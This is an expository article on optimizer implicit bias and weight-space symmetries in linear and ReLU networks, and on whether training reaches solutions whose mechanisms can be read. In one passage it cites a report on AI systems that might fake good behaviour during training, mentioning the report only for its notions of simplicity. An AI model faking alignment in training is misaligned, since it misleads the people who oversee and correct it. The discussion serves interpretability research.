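# Optimizer implicit bias and whether trained weights reveal the simplest mechanism

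## What does it mean for training to find the simplest mechanism?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. In most networks, many settings of the weights match the examples equally well, and the algorithm ends at one of them. Implicit bias is a training method's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others when no penalty in the training objective accounts for it. Many researchers believe that this bias favors simple solutions, but "simple" has several meanings in this literature. People who look inside networks hope to find a simple mechanism, which is a sequence of internal steps from input to output that a person could write down briefly and check. This kind of simplicity matters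 most to them, and it is also the hardest to measure.

### Weights, layers and gradient descent

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of weights (a matrix), adds a constant to each result, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of a layer. Neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons. The training examples specify the network's inputs and desired outputs, but not what the hidden neurons should compute. The values of these neurons on a given input, called activations, vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

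*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of any deep learning system: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The objective is usually a loss, a single number that measures how badly the outputs miss their targets. The basic learning rule is gradient descent, which at each step subtracts from every weight a small multiple of the loss's slope with respect to that weight. The gradient is the list of these slopes. Anyone with access to the system can record all of these quantities, and Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of building a theory to how the ingredients interact, not to a lack of measurements.

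The smallest useful example is a network with two weights and one hidden neuron, f(x) = w2 w1 x, trained to return its input unchanged. With squared error and inputs of typical size one, the loss is (w2 w1 − 1)². Its slope is 2(w2 w1 − 1)w2 for w1 and 2(w2 w1 − 1)w1 for w2. At w1 = 2 and w2 = 1, the loss is 1 and the slopes are 2 and 4. A step of size 0.1 moves the weights to 1.8 and 0.6, whose product is 1.08, and the loss falls to 0.0064. Each weight's update depends on the other weight, because its slope contains that weight. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the same holds in large networks, where the update to a single weight can depend on the current value of every other weight.

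Calculating the slopes over a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates them at each step from a small random batch of examples. The estimates are correct on average, but each one is slightly off, which makes the weights jitter as they move toward lower loss.

### Why a perfect fit leaves the weights undecided

The two-weight network fits its target exactly whenever w1 w2 = 1. This is one condition on two unknowns, so the solutions form a curve, with points (w1, w2) including (1, 1), (2, 0.5), (100, 0.01) and (−1, −1). The network computes the same function at every point on the curve. Both slopes of the loss contain the factor w2 w1 − 1, which is zero on the curve, so gradient descent stops at whichever point on the curve it reaches. The run that began at (2, 1) ends near (1.79, 0.56), and a run that begins at (1, 2) ends near (0.56, 1.79).

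The solution set is the set of all weight settings that reach the lowest possible training loss. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, describe a model as overparameterized when it has more parameters than training data. The loss then typically has many minimizers, and the training method and its settings strongly influence which one training finds.

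Models in a solution set can differ in what they compute as well as in how they compute it. Suppose the model f(x1, x2) = a x1 + b x2 is trained on a single example, in which both inputs are 1 and the output should be 1. Any a and b that add up to 1 fit this example. The model outputs x1 if a = 1 and b = 0, and x2 if a = 0 and b = 1, so these two solutions disagree whenever the inputs differ. Levine gives a less abstract example. A program learns to play a game in which it must reach a coin, and in training the coin is always at the right-hand end. "Move right" and "go to the coin" fit that experience equally well, but they lead to different behavior when the coin is elsewhere.

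### Implicit bias and explicit penalties

The traditional way to single out one solution is to change the objective. Adding γ(w1² + w2²) to the loss of the two-weight network, where γ is a small positive number, means that the points on the curve no longer all have the same loss. The sum of the squared weights is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, 0.5), and just over 10,000 at (100, 0.01). The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the smallest sum, so they are the minimum-norm solutions. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, is equivalent to this penalty under plain gradient descent. An explicit penalty also reduces accuracy. With γ = 0.01, the best product of the two weights is 0.99 instead of 1, because the smaller weights reduce the penalty by more than they increase the error.

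Implicit bias involves no such term. In the model a x1 + b x2 with its one training example, the loss is (a + b − 1)², and its slope is the same for a as for b, so gradient descent always changes both weights by equal amounts. If it starts at a = b = 0, it ends at a = b = 0.5, which is the minimum-norm solution even though the loss doesn't penalize large weights. If it starts at a = 1 and b = −1, it ends at a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, which fits the example equally well but has a larger norm. The preference comes from both the update rule and the starting point, so a description of an implicit bias has to specify both.

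Different update rules can bias training toward different solutions. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have judged optimizers too much by their speed. On a bowl-shaped loss with one lowest point, optimizers differ only in how fast they reach it. A neural network's loss has many low points, and the optimizer also affects what kind of solution training ends with. This is true of Adam and Muon, two widely used optimizers that rescale the gradient before each step.

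### Norm, rank and singular values

Claims that training favours "small" or "low-rank" weights rest on three ideas from linear algebra, including singular values. For example, the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns an arrow (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y). It stretches (1, 1) to three times its length, giving (3, 3), and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Any other arrow is a sum of multiples of these two. The stretching factors, 3 and 1, are the singular values of M. In general, a matrix turns a circle of arrows into an ellipse, and its singular values are the stretching factors along the ellipse's axes.

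The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, or equivalently the number of independent directions it acts on. M, with factors 3 and 1, has rank 2. If the factor 1 were replaced with zero, the matrix would flatten every arrow onto a single line and have rank 1.

A norm measures overall size. The usual one for weights, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For M that sum is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, which equals the sum of the squared singular values, 9 + 1. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 3. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, here 4. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, here 6.

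Two close relatives of M show what these measures register and what they miss.

| Rows of the matrix | Singular values | Rank | Sum of squares | Zero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3, 1 | 2 | 10 | none |
| (3, 0) and (0, 1) | 3, 1 | 2 | 10 | two |
| (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 0 | 1 | 9 | none |

The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches by the same factors as M, but along the coordinate axes, so each output depends on only one input. The two matrices have the same rank, singular values and Frobenius norm, but the ℓ1 norm is 4 for this matrix and 6 for M. By contrast, the lowest-rank matrix in the table has no zero entries.

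### Three meanings of "simple"

A function is simple if its outputs follow a simple pattern, however the network computes them. A straight line, for example, is simpler than a curve that wiggles. Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions (or the simple parts of a function) first or only, usually refers to this sense. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of simplicity in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*. They fit a polynomial to the network's output along a straight line between two data points, multiply the absolute value of each coefficient by the degree of its term, and add up the results. An output that rises in a straight line with coefficient 1 scores 1, and adding a degree-five term with coefficient 0.2 raises the score to 2. Because the score depends only on outputs, it is the same at every point of the curve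 w1 w2 = 1.

Weights can be called simple if they have a small norm, a low rank or few non-zero entries. These properties can conflict, as the table shows, and they depend on how the weights express the function. Multiplying x by weights of 1 and 1 returns x, and so does multiplying it by 100 and 0.01, but the squares of the second pair sum to about 5,000 times as much. Zhang and colleagues give this dependence as a reason to measure simplicity on outputs instead.

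A simple mechanism has a short description that a person can check. Several recent works make this precise by measuring length. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adds the length of an explanation, written in a language humans understand, to the amount of correction it needs where it fails to match the network's behaviour. A vague explanation may be short, but it needs a lot of correction. The opposite extreme is a complete record of every multiplication and addition the network performs on an input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accepts that record as a valid explanation, both causal and falsifiable, and faults it only for its lack of simplicity.

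The three senses are easy to confuse. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, calls talk of simplicity in that debate "problematically vague" and separates two notions. Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program needed to write a network's algorithm in ordinary code, which depends on the choice of programming language. Parameter simplicity is roughly the number of weights the network uses to implement the algorithm. Re-writing simplicity is the closer of the two to a simple mechanism, but the shortest program for a task need not be one that a person can follow.

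The senses of "simplest" can differ widely even for a network with a very simple function, copying two inputs to two outputs. Suppose this is a deep linear network, with a first weight matrix W1, a second weight matrix W2, and no nonlinearity between them. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that W1 can be any invertible matrix, as long as W2 is its inverse. If both matrices have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), each hidden neuron carries one input, and the mechanism is easy to see from the weights. If W1 is instead the matrix M, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the hidden neurons carry 2x1 + x2 and x1 + 2x2, and W2 has to separate the two inputs again.

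A preference for small norm would rule out M, since the eight squared weights then sum to about 11.1, compared with 4 for the plain version. But it would not favour the plain version over one where W1 rotates the pair of inputs by 45 degrees and W2 rotates it back. The squared weights still sum to 4, but the rotated version is harder to read because both hidden neurons mix both inputs. A person would soon spot the rotation with two neurons, but with a thousand, an arbitrary rotation takes 499,500 independent numbers to specify, even though the network only copies its inputs.

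The central question is therefore whether a network that computes a simple function, or has simple weights, also has a simple mechanism. Simon and colleagues list a version of this question as an open problem. They ask whether deep learning minimizes some notion of complexity, and name three candidates: Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output), circuit size, and weight norm. They also ask whether the structures that interpretability researchers look for would emerge as the solution to that minimization.

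### Why interpretability depends on which solution training reaches

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the product of ordinary training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". According to Simon and colleagues, many researchers work on the assumption that activations encode the variables of an internal computation, called features, that successive layers combine features in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms people can at least partly understand. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour.

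If we treat single neurons as the features, those assumptions hold for some members of the copying network's solution set and fail for others. The choice of solution also matters in larger networks, and *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) treats differences in interpretability within one solution set as a basic difficulty in analyzing deep networks. If training reliably reached readable solutions, researchers could work more or less directly from the weights. Otherwise, they must first find a better description of the same computation, then show that it reflects the network and is not an artifact of their method.

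Some methods search for such a description directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that gives the shortest total description of its behaviour. The components must be faithful to the original network and individually simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also seeks short descriptions of the weights in use, but cautions that these are only a proxy for short descriptions of the computation, and that nobody yet has a general measure of how simple a computation is.

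The question also matters in practice, because the coin-seeking program and the right-moving program earn the same training score, and a test on similar levels will not separate them. Someone who could read the mechanism might tell them apart before the coin moves. Levine poses a small instance of the general problem to mathematicians, using a network that adds whole numbers on a clock face. Some of the perfect solutions have unusually many nearly perfect weight settings around them, which is one geometric sense of simplicity. Levine asks whether the solutions that are simplest in this sense must all use a known mechanism, built from sine and cosine waves, that people can read from the weights. A counterexample would show that the geometrically simplest solutions do not always use the mechanism people know how to read.

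## How different can the weights be when the function is the same?

The network that copies its two inputs is a small example of how different the weights of two perfect solutions can be. If W1 has rows (3, 2) and (4, 3), and W2 has rows (3, −2) and (−4, 3), the hidden neurons compute 3x1 + 2x2 and 4x1 + 3x2. The first output is 3(3x1 + 2x2) − 2(4x1 + 3x2), which equals x1, and the second is −4(3x1 + 2x2) + 3(4x1 + 3x2), which equals x2.

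The squares of these eight weights sum to 76, compared with 4 when W1 and W2 are both the identity matrix. The larger weights don't change the function because their contributions mostly cancel. For the input (1, 1), for example, the first output is 15 − 14 = 1.

The 45-degree rotation from the previous section also has a sum of 4, and so does a version with 100 hidden neurons. Every neuron in that version receives x1 with weight 0.1, while half receive x2 with weight 0.1 and half with weight −0.1. W2 is W1 with rows and columns exchanged. All 400 weights are 0.1 or −0.1, so their squares sum to 4. Every neuron mixes x1 and x2, and deleting any one neuron changes each output by at most 0.02 when the inputs lie between −1 and 1.

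| Version | What the hidden neurons carry | Hidden neurons | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | x1 and x2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rotated | 0.71(x1 − x2) and 0.71(x1 + x2) | 2 | 4 |
| Spread | 0.1(x1 + x2) in 50 neurons, 0.1(x1 − x2) in the other 50 | 100 | 4 |
| Cancelling | 3x1 + 2x2 and 4x1 + 3x2 | 2 | 76 |

The sum of squared weights cannot go below 4. With two hidden neurons, W2 must undo W1, so wherever W1 stretches by a factor s, W2 stretches by 1/s. Each such pair adds s² + 1/s² to the sum, and this amount is at least 2, with equality only when s = 1. W1 has two stretch factors, so the minimum is 4, and any W1 that only rotates or reflects reaches it. In the cancelling version, the factors are about 6.16 and 0.16. Wider hidden layers have the same minimum.

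### Every perfect fit in a two-layer linear network

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe, 2025) gives exact formulas for the whole solution set of a linear network with one hidden layer. It starts from a change of weights that replaces W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix. The function stays the same because the two middle factors cancel in the new product, W2Q⁻¹QW1. If both weight matrices start as the identity and Q has rows (3, 2) and (4, 3), the result is the cancelling version in the table.

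These changes do not produce every solution, because a hidden layer can also carry information that the outputs don't need. For example, a copying task might have four inputs, of which the network must still return only x1 and x2. In training, x3 varies and x4 is always zero. Three hidden neurons could carry x1 + x3, x2 and x3, and the second layer could recover x1 by subtracting x3 from x1 + x3. The weights from x4 could take any values, since they multiply zero throughout training. In Braun, Grant and Saxe's terms, x1 and x2 are relevant directions, x3 is irrelevant, and x4 is unobserved.

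X is the matrix whose columns are the training inputs, and Y holds the targets in the same order. Σxx is the average of xxᵀ over the training examples and Σyx is the average of yxᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The squared error is minimized exactly when W2W1Σxx = Σyx. The smallest-norm product W2W1 that meets this condition is ΣyxΣxx⁺, where ⁺ denotes an inverse that leaves out the directions a matrix sends to zero. The singular value decomposition of this product, USVᵀ, separates it into relevant input directions (V), stretching factors (S) and output directions (U). Four classes of solution differ in what the weights minimize besides the training loss.

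| Class | What the weights also minimize | Form of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | W2W1Σxx = Σyx |
| Least-squares | ‖W2W1‖², the size of the overall function | W2W1 = ΣyxΣxx⁺ = USVᵀ |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W1X‖² + ‖W2‖², hidden activity plus output weights | W1 = R√N OᵀX⁺ + Γ2Pu, W2 = M√N Rᵀ |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖², all the weights | W1 = R√S Vᵀ, W2 = U√S Rᵀ |

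R is any matrix whose columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other. MNOᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the part of the targets that a linear network can fit. Γ2Pu stands for arbitrary weights from unobserved inputs. For the copying network, U, S and V are all the identity matrix, so the minimum weight-norm solutions are W1 = R and W2 = Rᵀ. The identity, rotated and spread versions correspond to three choices of R.

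The general class has an explicit form as well:

W1 = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ1Pi + Γ2Pu

W2 = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ3(I − HH⁺)

The terms that contain Q do the task. Q can be any matrix with independent columns, one for each relevant direction. Pi picks out the irrelevant inputs, and Γ1, Γ2 and Γ3 hold almost arbitrary weights. Ψ cancels whatever the irrelevant inputs add to the hidden directions in use, as the subtraction of x3 did in the example. H is the matrix of hidden activations, W1X, so Γ3 multiplies only hidden directions that no training input reaches. The only restriction on Γ1 is that the hidden layer must have enough spare directions for the cancellation to work. Least-squares solutions need one more term in W2 to cancel the effect of unobserved inputs.

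In the four-input task, x4 is always zero in training, so a general solution may respond in any way to nonzero values of x4. In a least-squares solution, x4 may affect the hidden layer, but the second layer must cancel that effect. A minimum representation-norm solution has zero weights from x3 but can have any weights from x4, because those weights never affect hidden activity in training. In a minimum weight-norm solution, all weights from x3 and x4 are zero. All of these solutions belong to the general class, and the minimum weight-norm solutions also belong to the least-squares class. The minimum representation-norm solutions generally do not, since x4 can still change their outputs. The two minimum-norm classes coincide when the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with equal variance).

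The analysis makes no assumption about the training data or the learning algorithm. It requires only that the hidden layer be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. It therefore describes the weights a network could end up with, but does not determine which of them gradient descent reaches.

### What the hidden layer can look like

Neuroscientists often compare brains and artificial networks by recording their responses to a set of stimuli and tabulating how similar the responses are for each pair of stimuli. For a linear network, Braun, Grant and Saxe use the table of dot products, HᵀH. In the identity version of the copying network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce hidden activations at right angles. The rotated and spread versions preserve that angle. In the cancelling version, the same inputs produce (3, 4) and (2, 3), which are only about 3 degrees apart,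 although the network still copies both inputs exactly.

General and least-squares solutions allow almost any pattern of similarity, and the paper calls such hidden layers task-agnostic. The training data completely determines the similarity table for both minimum-norm classes, whose hidden layers the paper calls task-specific. The table is ONOᵀ for minimum representation-norm solutions and XᵀVSVᵀX for minimum weight-norm solutions.

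The researchers used a task with 16 items arranged in a hierarchy. Each item was a random input vector, and its 31 targets recorded which categories it belonged to. A pea, for instance, is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal. The researchers drew an elephant as a grid of hidden activations (16 neurons by 16 items), computed weights that came close to producing it, and used gradient descent to remove the remaining error. The resulting network solved the task perfectly, even though its hidden activations formed a picture of an elephant and the similarities between items' activations were unrelated to the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items close together in the hierarchy had similar activations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities reflected both the hierarchy and chance resemblances among the random inputs.

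Even these task-specific solutions looked arbitrary when examined one neuron at a time, because R can mix the neurons without changing any dot product. A small norm therefore removes the elephant but doesn't prevent this mixing.

The same freedom undermines some common ways of comparing networks. In another simulation, Braun, Grant and Saxe moved networks with 16 hidden neurons at random through the solution set, 100 steps at a time. They fitted a linear decoder to the hidden layer at the start of the walk, and its error soon grew, although the network's own outputs on the training data stayed correct. They also measured how well linear regression could predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The accuracy of these predictions depended more on the class of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function, so networks with different functions could score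 highly.

Trained networks show a milder mismatch between the features that dominate a hidden layer and the features the network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on new data, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters, defined by the easy feature alone.

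### What noise and generalization can select

Braun, Grant and Saxe tested three practical advantages that the task-specific solutions might have, starting with robustness to input noise. If independent noise with variance σ² disturbs every input, the expected loss rises by (σ²/2)‖W2W1‖². This depends only on the product of the weights, so exactly the least-squares solutions minimize it, including those whose hidden layers have structure unrelated to the task. All four versions of the copying network pass input noise on to the outputs in the same way.

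When noise is added to the weights, suitably scaled in each layer, the expected loss is (‖W1X‖² + ‖W2‖²)/2P plus a constant, where P is the number of training examples. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize this expression. Suppose the training inputs of the copying network are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two squared norms then sum to 76 for the cancelling version and to 4 for the others, so small random changes to the weights cause about 19 times as much squared error in the cancelling version. Raising its top-left weight of W2 by 1 percent, from 3 to 3.03, changes the first output for the input (1, 1) from 1 to 1.15. In the identity version, raising the same weight by 1 percent changes that output from 1 to 1.01. The identity, rotated and spread versions tie on this measure, so the readable one is no more robust to small weight noise than the other two.

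Requiring a network to generalize well narrows down its weights very little. The researchers derived all the solutions that fit the training data perfectly and also make the smallest possible error on a second dataset. The second dataset constrains only the product W2W1, and only in directions that the training data left unobserved. Any hidden layer that fits the training data can also achieve the smallest possible error on the second dataset. In this setting, a good test score is therefore no evidence that the hidden layer reflects the task.

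### What changes with a nonlinearity

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes much of the freedom to rotate hidden values without changing the function. For example, applying ReLU to hidden values of 1 and −1 gives 1 and 0. Rotating them by 45 degrees first gives about 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the opposite rotation then restores 1 and −1. The results differ because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and the rotation changes each neuron's value.

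Several changes still leave the outputs alone:

- Permutation reorders the neurons of a hidden layer together with all their weights. A layer of 1,024 neurons has so many orderings that the number of them has 2,640 digits.
- Rescaling multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias (the constant it adds) by a positive number c and divides its outgoing weights by c. It works because ReLU turns cz into c times what it makes of z.
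- Duplication adds a copy of a neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both.
- An idle neuron has arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. It responds to inputs but affects nothing.
- Unused input directions, such as a pixel that is black in every training image, can have any weights in the first layer.

The first four of these preserve the function on every input, but the last preserves the outputs only for inputs like those in the training data. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) also describes permutation and rescaling for convolutional layers and residual blocks, which are standard components of larger networks.

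Permutation only relabels the neurons, so it doesn't make a network harder to read. Rescaling makes the size of a single weight a poor guide to its importance, because an inverse change in the next layer may offset it. Duplication and idle neurons make the network even harder to read, because duplication splits one step of the computation into several and idle neurons add activity that has no role in it.

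Braun, Grant and Saxe tested this freedom on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on 50,000 images, starting from small weights. One trained network had a task-specific similarity table, in which the digit classes stood out. The researchers then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, viewed together, formed a picture of two elephants. They required the network to keep assigning every training image to the same digit, which is a looser condition than keeping the function unchanged because the scores behind each answer could change. In a stricter test, they used only changes that preserve the function exactly, like those listed above, and these were enough to remove visible signs of the task from the similarity table.

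They also compared the noise tolerance of ordinary trained networks and altered copies, using eight random starting points. With almost no noise, all of them had the same test error. Input noise hurt only the copies with added weights on unused input directions. Weight noise hurt the copies with rescaled, idle or duplicate neurons more than the originals. It hurt the copies with duplicates less than the other two kinds, because independent errors in a neuron and its duplicate partly average out. The pattern agrees with the linear theorems, but it comes from one small task and from solutions that the researchers built on purpose, whereas training produced the task-specific versions.

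### When the function determines the weights

For some ReLU networks, permutation and rescaling are the only weight changes that preserve the function, because each neuron bends the function at the point where it switches on. For example, 2·max(0, x − 1) is zero up to x = 1 and then rises with slope 2. If a single hidden neuron computes it, that neuron must switch on at x = 1, and its incoming and outgoing weights must multiply to 2. Incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and 2 meet these conditions, as do weights of 2 and 1 with a doubled bias, but the two solutions differ only by rescaling.

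*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) turned this idea into a method for recovering weights from outputs alone. A ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces, and the boundaries between them mark the inputs at which some neuron switches on or off. A first-layer neuron's boundary is straight, and its equation gives the neuron's weights and bias up to scale and sign. A later neuron's boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron, and the amount of bending reveals the weight between them. Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

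Their theorem has two main conditions. Every switch of a neuron must leave a visible change in the function, and the boundaries of every two connected neurons must cross. It also excludes a set of exceptional networks so thin that random weights have zero probability of landing in it. Later work asked which architectures have any weights that meet conditions of this kind:

- Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that such weights exist when no layer is wider than the one before it.
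- Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved the same for networks in which no layer is narrower than the input.
- Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended the result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two neurons each.

In each case the suitable weights fill a region of positive volume, so random weights have some chance of landing there. Inside the region that Grillo and Montúfar construct, any two weight settings with the same function differ only by permutation and rescaling. The "most" in their title refers to architectures, not to weight settings within an architecture.

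Outside such regions, hidden symmetries appear, which are weight changes other than permutation and rescaling that preserve the function. One source is a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers that are never active together. Suppose the first layer computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and a neuron in the second layer computes max(0, b − 1 + wa). When x is positive, b is zero, and any w that is zero or negative keeps the second-layer neuron off. When x is negative, a is zero and w has no effect. The network therefore computes the same function whether w is −1 or −1,000. Grigsby and colleagues describe other sources, including neurons that never switch on and later layers that erase distinctions made by earlier ones.

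They also estimated how common these symmetries are at the start of training. For each of several small architectures, they drew 5,000 random weight settings and counted the independent ways small weight changes could alter the function. A count below the theoretical maximum points to a hidden symmetry. With three hidden layers and an input of the same width, 25% of the settings reached the maximum at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With five hidden layers, the shares fell to 1%, 3% and 5%. Widening the hidden layers while keeping the input at five dimensions slightly lowered the share. These results suggest that depth makes hidden symmetries common, although the counts can come out too low because they rely on a finite sample of inputs, and the networks were untrained and far smaller than those in use.

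In deeper networks, the weights can also vary in ways that a layer-by-layer check would miss. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) reports that with one hidden layer, almost all weight settings have only the permutation and rescaling symmetries. With two hidden layers, the second receives only non-negative numbers, so a neuron there with non-negative weights and bias never switches off and acts as a linear function. Such a neuron can compensate when another neuron's weights and bias change sign, because max(0, z) equals z + max(0, −z). The paper also constructs networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is determined by its own function but the whole network is not. Grillo and Montúfar also found networks whose weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no neuron can be removed.

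The theorems do not apply to the copying function. A ReLU network can copy any value z with two neurons, as max(0, z) − max(0, −z). Four hidden neurons can therefore carry the positive and negative parts of x1 and x2, or of 3x1 + 2x2 and 4x1 + 3x2, and the second layer can recover the inputs from either set. As before, any invertible Q works. The switches of the paired neurons cancel in the output, leaving a function too simple to determine which Q the network uses.

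The theorems also assume more knowledge than training data provides. They fix the architecture in advance, which rules out a wider network with duplicate or idle neurons, and they generally take the function as known for every input. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) studies when a finite set of inputs is enough to recover the weights up to permutation and rescaling. A training set is finite and may leave some input directions unobserved. In the MNIST networks, the weights on such directions could change without affecting any training output, but the same changes altered the function on noisy images.

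## Which solution does gradient descent reach in a deep linear network?

A single run of gradient descent reaches only one of the perfect solutions that Braun, Grant and Saxe's formulas describe. A quantity that stays constant during training largely determines which one. It is exactly constant under gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent whose steps are so small that the weights move along a smooth curve.

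### A quantity that training leaves unchanged

In the two-weight network f(x) = w2 w1 x with target product 1, gradient flow changes the weights at these rates:

dw1/dt = 2(1 − w2 w1)w2

dw2/dt = 2(1 − w2 w1)w1

Multiplying the first line by w1 and the second by w2 makes the right-hand sides identical. The squares of the two weights therefore grow or shrink at the same rate, so w1² − w2² keeps its starting value. The weights move along the curve defined by this constant difference until they reach the solution curve w1 w2 = 1.

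The starting weights also determine how large the final weights are. If d is the constant difference, the squares of the final weights sum to √(d² + 4), which is smallest when d = 0.

| Start (w1, w2) | Difference of squares | End | Sum of squares at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (0.1, 0.05) | 0.0075 | (1.002, 0.998) | 2.00001 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (2, 0.1) | 3.99 | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.46 |

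Small starting weights cannot differ by much, so they lead close to the minimum-norm solution even when one is twice the other. Large starting weights do so only if they are equal in size, as at (2, 2). The run from (2, 0.1) remains unbalanced and ends with one weight four times the other.

A start at (0.1, −0.1) is an exception. Gradient descent moves from there to (0, 0) and stops, because both slopes are zero at that point, although the loss is 1. The point is called a saddle because the loss falls in some directions from it and rises in others. From almost any other small start, gradient descent passes near this saddle and then moves away.

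Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this conserved difference for single weights. The matrix version needs one more symbol, G, for the slope of the loss with respect to the product W2W1:

dW1/dt = −W2ᵀG

dW2/dt = −GW1ᵀ

Multiplying the first line on the right by W1ᵀ gives −W2ᵀGW1ᵀ, and so does multiplying the second on the left by W2ᵀ. Adding each resulting equation to its transpose shows that W1W1ᵀ and W2ᵀW2 change at the same rate, so W1W1ᵀ − W2ᵀW2 is constant. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, apply this proof to each pair of neighbouring layers in a network with any number of layers. The law dates from 2018 papers by Arora and co-authors and by Du and co-authors.

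Each diagonal entry of the constant matrix is the sum of one hidden neuron's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two neurons' incoming weights minus the dot product of their outgoing weights. If the matrix is zero, the weights are balanced. Both layers then have the same nonzero singular values, and the output directions of W1 in the hidden layer are the same as the input directions of W2.

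The law rules out some solutions of the copying network, depending on the starting weights. In the cancelling version, whose squared weights sum to 76, the constant matrix has rows (−12, 36) and (36, 12). Gradient flow can reach this version only from starting weights with the same constant matrix, and the squares of any such weights sum to more than 53. The identity, rotated and spread versions are all balanced, so the law does not determine which of them gradient flow reaches.

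Real training takes finite steps, so the conservation law holds only approximately. In the two-weight network, a step of size η multiplies the difference w1² − w2² by 1 − η²g², where g is 2(w2 w1 − 1). The earlier run from (2, 1) to (1.79, 0.56), with steps of 0.1, loses 4 percent of the difference in its first step. Gradient flow from the same start would end near (1.82, 0.55). *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that noise and finite steps together can erase traces of the initialization that gradient flow may preserve.

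### Strong directions come first

The conservation law concerns how the layers share a function. To find out which functions the network passes through on the way, Saxe and colleagues solved the equations of motion. They assumed whitened inputs and a start whose singular directions already match those of the target. Each direction then evolves independently. For a balanced start, the strength a of a direction in the product W2W1 follows

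da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where s is its strength in the target. The factor s − a stops the growth once the direction is right. The factor a makes growth slow at first, since the slope for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other layer, and both are tiny. Starting from strength a0, the solution is

a(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a0).

Suppose the target is the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which stretches (1, 1) by 3 and (1, −1) by 1. If both directions start at strength 0.001, their strengths grow as follows, where time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

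| Time | Strength along (1, 1), target 3 | Strength along (1, −1), target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 |

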